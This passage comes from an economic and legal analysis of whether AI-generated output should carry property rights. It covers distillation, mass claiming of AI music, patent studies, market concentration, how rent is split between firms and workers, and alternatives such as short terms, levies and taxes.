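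Existing copyright exceptions might cover distillation. American courts that treat training on books as fair use could treat training on a chatbot's answers the same way. Fair use would be harder to establish, though, because it depends partly on harm to the market for the original, and the Boston company might compete directly with the chatbot. Henderson and Lemley point out that the large developers rely on fair use to train on other people's work while trying to deny the same freedom to their competitors. In the EU, companies may copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining unless its owner has reserved the right. A developer that owned its model's answers would presumably reserve it.

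Losing such a case would hurt an open-weight developer more than a closed one, which can withdraw the model from its own servers and replace it. The Boston company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those people would probably not infringe by running the model, unless it had memorised particular answers, but a business might avoid using it until a court had settled the question.

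### Filling a field with claims

Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks each day, or about 33 million a year. If Ukraine's automatic right applied to them and the rate stayed the same, more than 800 million tracks would have an owner after 25 years. Nobody has documented a firm using AI output to make claims in bulk, but such claims would be hard to see because neither Ukraine's right nor Britain's has a register.

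The harm to small firms would depend on whether independent creation was a defence. If the right covered only copying, a game studio would not need to search 800 million tracks before releasing its own music. It would need permission only to use a track it had found. If it could not find the owner, it could generate a substitute for a few cents, because the low cost of generation that leads to so many claims also makes tracks easy to replace.

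Using the defence costs money, however. In copyright cases a plaintiff can often prove copying indirectly, by showing that the two works are very similar and that the defendant could have come across the earlier one. Almost anybody could have come across a track on a streaming service. Records of how the studio made its music would help, but a small studio might still settle, because fighting the case would cost more than the music earned. Someone with millions of tracks could use software to look for similar songs and demand payment.

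In 2020 the lawyer Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin used an algorithm to generate about 68 billion short melodies and put them in the public domain to protect songwriters from suits over accidental copying. If the law automatically granted property rights in AI outputs, a firm could generate melodies the same way and own them.

If the right also covered independent production, firms would have to search existing claims before selling a product. Suppose a large chemical company has claimed 100,000 formulas that a model generated for battery materials, and a start-up wants to sell a material in the same field. If software narrows the list to 50 formulas and a lawyer charges $200 to check each, the search costs $10,000, before any licence fees. The large company faces similar searches, but it can spread the cost over more products and exchange licences with other large firms, as chip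 makers do with patents. AI would also lower the cost of searching, so the burden might grow much more slowly than the number of claims.

Registration fees would limit the problem under either kind of right. A fee of $50 per track would cost the people who upload AI tracks to Deezer $4.5 million a day, and hardly any of those tracks earn $50.

### What exclusive rights do for small firms

The best evidence that exclusivity helps new firms comes from patents. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) studied first patent applications by American start-ups since 2001, comparing applicants who drew lenient and strict examiners, as Sampat and Williams did for genes. Start-ups that won their first patent because they drew a lenient examiner had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth after five years, and went on to produce more and better inventions.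 The main reason was easier access to money from venture capital funds, banks and the stock market.

A patent also helps a small firm sell an idea that it cannot bring to market alone. A buyer wants to see the idea before paying for it, but may then have no need to pay. Gans, Hsu and Stern, in *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market for Ideas* (2008), found that start-ups became significantly more likely to reach a licensing deal once the patent office had indicated that it would grant the patent. The effect was strongest for firms without other protection, such as copyright or an established reputation.

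An output right could similarly help a two-person studio with a set of AI-generated characters, or a start-up with an AI-designed material that no human can claim to have invented. If the right arose automatically, the firm could show its work to a large buyer without waiting years for a patent.

But the gains would probably be much smaller than those from patents. Investors can see from a patent that an examiner found the invention new, and the patent also stops rivals who reach the same invention independently. An automatic right against copying does neither. Anyone could obtain one in seconds, and a buyer who liked the characters could prompt a model for something close to them. Farre-Mensa and colleagues also measured the growth of firms that won patents but not their rivals' losses, so some of the 80% may be sales that other firms would have made.

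Helping small firms doesn't necessarily make a market less concentrated. Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002) found that start-ups with strong intellectual property tended to cooperate with established companies through licences and acquisitions, while those without it were more likely to compete with them. An output right could make an AI start-up more valuable, but the start-up might still be sold to a leading developer.

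### The forces that already shape the market

Computing, data, skilled staff and access to customers affect who can compete in AI much more than ownership of outputs does. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), describe fierce competition among the leading developers but expect economies of scale to push towards concentration. A model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to serve to one more customer, so the firm with the most customers can spread the training cost most widely. They also worry about companies that own several stages of production, such as a cloud business that trains its own models and sells computing to its rivals.

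McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) argues that lasting advantage comes less from any single output than from what a system learns through training and feedback, and that contracts determine who benefits from this learning. A property right in outputs would have little effect on that advantage, because a developer can learn from its customers' corrections without owning the text they correct.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), argue that entry into an industry depends on how well innovators can keep control of their knowledge and on whether entrants need assets that established firms own. They expect AI to become concentrated because a few firms control the necessary computing and infrastructure, even though knowledge about how to build models spreads easily. A property right in AI outputs that covered their use in training would slow the spread of that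 knowledge, which in their framework is the main force favouring entry, without changing who controls the infrastructure.

Open-weight models and falling prices work against concentration. A start-up no longer has to train a strong model to build a product, because it can rent or download one. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. If the agencies are right that it draws heavily on Fable, distillation is one reason people outside the leading companies can run a capable model themselves. Distillation may also reduce what the leading companies can earn from building the next model, which is their strongest argument against it.

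Harrigan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much losing access to distillation would raise a follower's costs. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to develop and a follower can build a slightly older equivalent for 10% of that, or $100 million. Distillation accounts for only part of the $900 million saving, because followers also benefit from better hardware and published research. If it accounts for a third, a follower that could no longer use it would have to spend $400 million. Fewer firms can raise $400 million than $100 million, so there would be fewer competitors just behind the leaders. If distillation accounts for a tenth of the saving, the follower's cost would rise only to $190 million.

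These numbers depend on several inferences, and the share of the saving that comes from distillation is unknown. Developers would have to hold the right or obtain it from users by contract, courts would have to apply it to training, and followers would have to lack a cheap substitute, such as the outputs of open-weight models whose owners allow distillation. If any of these three conditions fails, the right would have little effect on concentration among developers, and mass claiming would be a greater concern for the small firms that use their models. If all three hold, the right could matter as much to a follower as the price of computing, though it would not lower that price.

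Earlier rights are consistent with both outcomes. The European Commission found that the narrowed database right did little harm to competition, but seed firms merged after patents covered traits that rival breeders needed. A leading model's answers are more like those traits if competing developers cannot catch up without them. So far, the evidence on whether they can consists mainly of claims by companies and governments that want distillation stopped.

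## How income from exclusive rights is shared

Exclusive rights raise the price buyers pay, and the owner of the right receives the difference. In the example of the $600 program, $99,400 of the $100,000 in sales is rent. The owner is usually a firm, and its shareholders, managers and other employees may split that money very unevenly. For AI output, the developer that supplies the model may also take a share.

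### What employees receive from a patent

*Who Profits from Patents* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on this split. The study linked American patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of the applicants and their workers. All the firms were applying for their first patent, and the median firm had 17 employees. The study compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms in the same technical field and year whose applications it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar paths before the decision.

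Kline and colleagues predicted each patent's value from the characteristics of the firm and the application, based on how share prices had responded to listed companies' patents. For the bottom four fifths by predicted value, an initial allowance had no detectable effect on the firm or its workers. In the top fifth, it raised the surplus (the wage bill plus earnings before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee a year and wages by about $3,700. Workers therefore received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar, and most of the rest went to the owners. The firms also grew by about 22%.

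Pay rose by about $8,100 a year for employees in the top quarter of their firm's pay scale and did not detectably change for the other three quarters. Company officers' gains were large enough to account for the whole average increase. Inventors gained about $16,900 and other employees $2,200. Men's pay rose by 9%, while women's did not rise. New hires earned no more than they would have otherwise.

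Employees who were at the firm when it applied for a patent, and who stayed, gained about 61 cents for every extra dollar of surplus per worker, or 48 cents excluding inventors. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms share rent with the people they would find hardest to replace. Retention rose most in the groups whose pay rose most, which supports this conclusion. The researchers estimate that replacing an established employee costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year.

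Tax records miss some pay given as company shares. This probably matters little, because the figure was 27 cents in partnerships and similar firms, which rarely pay in shares. Large companies may share income differently from these small ones, and the study leaves out workers at rival firms that lost sales.

If firms share rent to keep employees who are hard to replace, they have less reason to share the rent from AI output. A studio whose characters depend on one illustrator's style has to pay that illustrator enough to stay, whereas a studio that owns characters generated from prompts can replace the person who wrote the prompts and still use the characters. Employees would therefore probably receive less than 30 cents of each dollar from an output right. Self-employed users who owned their output would keep the whole dollar, minus the developer's charges.

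### Patents and the top 1%

*Innovation and top income inequality* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2019) compared American states over several decades. Where innovation was higher, the richest received a larger share of income, but broader measures of inequality were not significantly higher. The link could arise because rich states can afford more research, so the study also used two sources of variation in innovation from outside each state. One was membership of the Senate committee that allocates federal money, some of it for research, and the other was knowledge spreading from innovation in other states. The results from both suggested that innovation raises top incomes.

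Aghion and colleagues found in a 2015 draft that patents per head accounted, on average, for about 17% of the rise in the top 1%'s share of income between 1975 and 2010. The correlation was temporary, as one would expect if rents last only until competitors catch up. Aghion and colleagues also found more upward social mobility in more innovative areas, mainly where new firms did the innovating.

These results are weak evidence about exclusivity. Aghion and colleagues use patents to measure innovation, so they cannot tell how much of the income came from the legal right and how much from having a better product. The think tank ITIF (2019) also reports a contrary result from Nikos Benos and Georgios Tsiachtsiras, who studied 29 countries between 1979 and 2012 and found that 10% more patents were associated with a 2.4% lower income share for the top 1%. Countries differ in taxes, unions and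 much else, so the link between patents and top incomes may depend more on institutions than on patents. If so, an output right could affect inequality differently in Ukraine and the United States.

### Labour's share of national income

Labour's share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) argue that a change in accounting explains the entire decline of this share in the United States. American statisticians used to treat software as a running cost, like electricity. In 1999 they began counting it as an investment, and in 2013 they did the same for research and for artistic originals such as films and books. They revised the earlier figures to match.

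Suppose a firm adds $1 million of value and pays $600,000 in wages, including $100,000 to programmers who write its in-house software. Under the old accounting method, labour's share is 60%. Under the new one, the software adds $100,000 to the firm's output, all of which counts as capital income. Labour's share falls to 54.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. Software, research and artistic originals grew from 8% of American investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017, so the adjustment has grown too. According to Koh and colleagues' 2019 draft, labour's share fell from 54.2% to about 51% over that period, but had no trend under the old method.

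The new method probably assigns too much of this income to capital. Founders and employees own about 52% of a typical start-up in its early funding rounds, and Koh and colleagues regard the return on those shares as partly payment for work. Official pay figures also leave out some kinds of stock options.

Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline in the Labor Share*, dispute the main result using the same data. They object that a single straight line from 1929 to 2018 mixes a slow, long-run rise in intellectual property investment with a fall in labour's share concentrated in recent decades. When they examine those decades separately, the share falls under either accounting method. They also find that depreciation offsets nearly all of the growth in this investment, because software goes out of date quickly. Labour's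 share of income after depreciation therefore barely depends on the accounting method.

The objection is strong but not decisive. Koh and colleagues tested a shorter period, 1975 to 2010, for corporations alone and again found no trend under the old method. Karabarbounis (2023) points out in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that results depend heavily on the start and end dates. Karabarbounis estimates that labour's share in the United States has fallen by 6.9 percentage points since 1946, and defends counting software as an investment because it earns its owners income in later years. Labour's share has also fallen in most large economies, which Karabarbounis attributes mainly to technology.

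In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) found that the shares of both labour and capital costs had fallen, while the share of pure profit had risen. Labour's share fell more in industries that became more concentrated. Pure profit is close to what this literature calls rent, but it can come from sources other than exclusive rights.

None of these studies isolates the effect of exclusivity, because the national accounts treat a patented invention and a secret one alike. Rent from an AI-written program would still lower labour's share under either method. Statisticians value a firm's in-house software largely at cost, so the program would enter the accounts as an investment of about $600. If the firm sold copies for $100,000, nearly all of that would be profit. An output right would make such profits more common and would lower labour's share unless the owners were workers.

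### How the value of an AI work divides

In Yang and Zhang's model, a good AI-generated work is worth 1 to the public. The seller receives φβ, where φ is the strength of protection, and buyers keep the rest. With β at 0.8, as in the earlier example, the seller gets 0.24 and buyers keep 0.76 when φ is 0.3. At full protection, the seller gets 0.80 and buyers keep 0.20. Buyers as a group can still gain from somewhat stronger protection, because it leads people to make more works.

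This split leaves nothing for the developer, because Yang and Zhang assume that competition holds the price of the tool down to cost. A developer without close rivals could charge more. The creator willing to pay most for the tool has a skill of 0.375 and only just breaks even by working by hand. At a protection strength of 0.3, that person expects to earn 0.117 from an AI work and has 0.1 in other costs, so would pay at most 0.017 for the tool. At full protection, the same work earns 0.39, and the highest price rises to 0.29 after the same costs.

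A single developer would charge less than that, to attract more users. The table uses the earlier example's values and shows totals per 1,000 creators, after costs. The single developer sets the price that earns it the most.

| Protection strength (φ) | Developers | Creators' income | Developer's income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Competing | 158 | 0 | 142 |
| 0.3 | Single | 157 | 1 | 115 |
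| 0.6 | Competing | 206 | 0 | 207 |
| 0.6 | Single | 170 | 27 | 168 |
| 1 | Competing | 340 | 0 | 110 |
| 1 | Single | 209 | 105 | 116 |

With competing developers, raising protection strength from 0.3 to 1 increases creators' income by 182. With a single developer, the same change increases creators' income by only 52 and the developer's by 104, so the developer gets two thirds of the extra income even though the law gives the right to the user.

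Buyers do best at the middle level of protection in both cases. In their own simulations, Yang and Zhang also find that the level of protection that is best for society as a whole is much higher than the level that is best for consumers. The model assumes that high prices never keep anyone from using a work, so it overstates buyers' gains, probably most at full protection.

A free rival would limit what the developer could charge. If anyone could download an open-weight model of quality 0.5, the developer of a model of quality 0.6 could charge at most 0.04 at full protection, instead of the 0.145 it would choose without a rival. The effect of an output right on the division of income therefore depends heavily on whether open-weight developers can keep up. A right that covered distillation would make it harder for them to do so.

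Some of the developer's income from an output right would go to chip makers and highly paid engineers. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites estimates that staff account for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model and computing hardware for 47 to 65%. These are shares of cost, however, and the developer's shareholders could keep any rent above it.

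Users currently receive most of the value of AI. Peukert reports an estimate that AI brings Americans about $97 billion a year more than they pay for it, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue, and describes the gap as about ten times. Researchers arrived at the $97 billion by offering people real money to give up access to AI and observing how much it took. That figure leaves out the losses of people whose work AI replaced. Industry revenue has grown quickly since, so the ratio may have changed.

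Users have received these gains with little or no exclusivity over what they generate. A property right in outputs would benefit users who sell their output, at the expense of the people who buy it. Users who generate text or pictures only for themselves would gain nothing, and would lose if the developer raised its prices because other users could earn more.

### Which owner would gain

Ownership also affects when the parties agree on a price. Suppose a games studio generates 1,000 characters, and one turns out to be worth $1 million and the rest nothing. Before anyone knows which one, each character is worth $1,000 on average, and AI developers competing for the studio's business would charge far less than that per character.

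If the developer owned the output, it could wait until the character succeeded and then ask for much of the $1 million, because the studio could not get the same character elsewhere. The studio could avoid this by insisting on ownership in its contract, but a hobbyist on the standard terms could not. A deployer that owned the output could demand a share from the hobbyist in the same way, although the developer could take part of the deployer's gain by charging it more for the model.

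If the studio owned the character, it would keep the $1 million minus the price of the tools. If nobody owned it, the studio would keep only what it earned from being first, and rivals and buyers would get the rest. Buyers are therefore best off when anything that people would have made anyway is in the public domain.

Developers have already shown interest in a share of their customers' gains. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that licensing, intellectual property agreements and pricing by results would share in the value that AI creates in fields such as drug discovery. A 2% royalty on a drug with $3 billion in sales would be $60 million, far more than most laboratories would pay for access to a model.

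Such agreements don't need an output right, because a drug company can promise a royalty by contract. The developer's bargaining power depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, and the drug company brings its own data and pays for the trials. A law that made the developer the first owner of the outputs would strengthen its bargaining position. Customers who had not agreed to a royalty might then need the developer's permission to sell what they had discovered.

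### Discoveries made by AI

Three hypothetical cases show how legal protection varies with the kind of discovery. In the first, an AI model proves a famous mathematical conjecture and writes the proof as code that a computer can check. Nobody can own the theorem, because neither copyright nor patent law covers mathematical truths. American copyright could cover passages that a mathematician wrote, but not lines that the model wrote alone. An output right could cover those lines, but its owner would earn very little from it, because mathematicians could use the theorem without copying the code.

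An algorithm could be worth more. Suppose a developer uses its own model to find a much faster way to compress video. American patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, though a patent can cover a specific technical use that a person invented. Secrecy could also protect the method, but only until the developer published it or somebody else found it.

A right against copying would protect only the developer's particular text and code, so anyone could write a new program that used the same method. A patent-style output right could let the owner charge everyone who used the method, even if a whole industry needed it. Giving the right to users would not spread ownership when a developer runs its own model, because the developer is also the user. The companies with the strongest unreleased models would own whatever they found with them.

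A protein is the easiest of the three to turn into a product. Suppose a model designs 100 proteins and laboratory tests show that ten bind to their target. Under the American inventorship rule, a scientist who had only asked for a protein that binds probably could not patent the ten. If one became an approved drug, its maker would still have data exclusivity.

An automatic output right would cover the 90 designs that failed as well as the ten that worked, before anyone had paid for a trial. If the right stopped only literal copying, a rival could change one amino acid and avoid it, much as Eli Lilly avoided Genentech's orphan exclusivity with its own growth hormone. A broader right could be very valuable, but the company paying for the trials might then have to share its income with whoever had claimed the sequence first.

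### Other ways to reach the same aims

A short term would limit rent without much administration. Suppose the $600 program earns its $100,000 evenly over ten years. A three-year right would bring in $30,000 and a one-year right $10,000, both many times the cost, and everyone could use the program for free afterwards. A short term does little to limit rent from a hit song that earns most of its money in the first months, and it does not help the developer of a drug that spends ten years in trials.

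Registration could limit the right further if the fee rose each year. If the fee were $50 in the first year, $500 in the second and $5,000 in the third, owners would keep paying only for outputs that earned more than the fee. Owners could also be required to show evidence of spending on testing or selection, an investment test that Ukraine's law lacks. The main drawback is that small owners would lose the right if they missed a deadline or could not afford the fee before their product found buyers.

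Peukert favours statutory licensing, in which developers may train on any published work and pay a levy set by a public authority. This would pay the people whose work trained the models without creating any right in AI output. In Peukert's simulations, statutory licensing usually does better than leaving creators and developers to negotiate, because finding and bargaining with millions of owners is expensive and some refuse. It also does better than free use, which gives creators less reason to make new work. These results depend on low administrative costs, and Peukert expects end users to bear much of the cost.

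A levy on each AI-generated work would be simpler, but setting it too high reduces revenue because fewer creators use AI. In the worked example with competing developers and a protection strength of 0.6, a levy of 0.04 raises 22 per 1,000 creators, and 54% of them use AI. A levy of 0.1 raises only 20, and 20% use AI. A government that mainly wanted to slow automation might prefer the higher levy, while one that wanted to fund artists would choose the lower.

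Governments can also tax the rent. A 50% tax on the $99,400 would leave the program's owner with $49,700, so writing it would still be profitable. The tax has to allow for failures, however. If a firm spends $60,000 writing 100 programs and only one succeeds, its profit is $40,000. A tax of $49,700 on the successful program alone would turn that into a $9,700 loss, whereas a 50% tax on the profit from all 100 would leave the firm $20,000.

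Ordinary taxes already collect some of this income. Kline and colleagues estimate that a valuable patent raised income tax by about $770 per worker, although the figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. But companies can move intellectual property to low-tax countries much more easily than factories, and some governments tax patent income at reduced rates to attract it. If a government created an output right and taxed the income from it at those reduced rates, it would lose much of the revenue that a tax on rent was meant to collect.

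A tax on rent works best for products that nobody would have made without exclusivity. For a program that someone would have written anyway, the tax returns part of the money to the public, but the price stays at $10 and the 10,000 people who would not pay that still go without the program.
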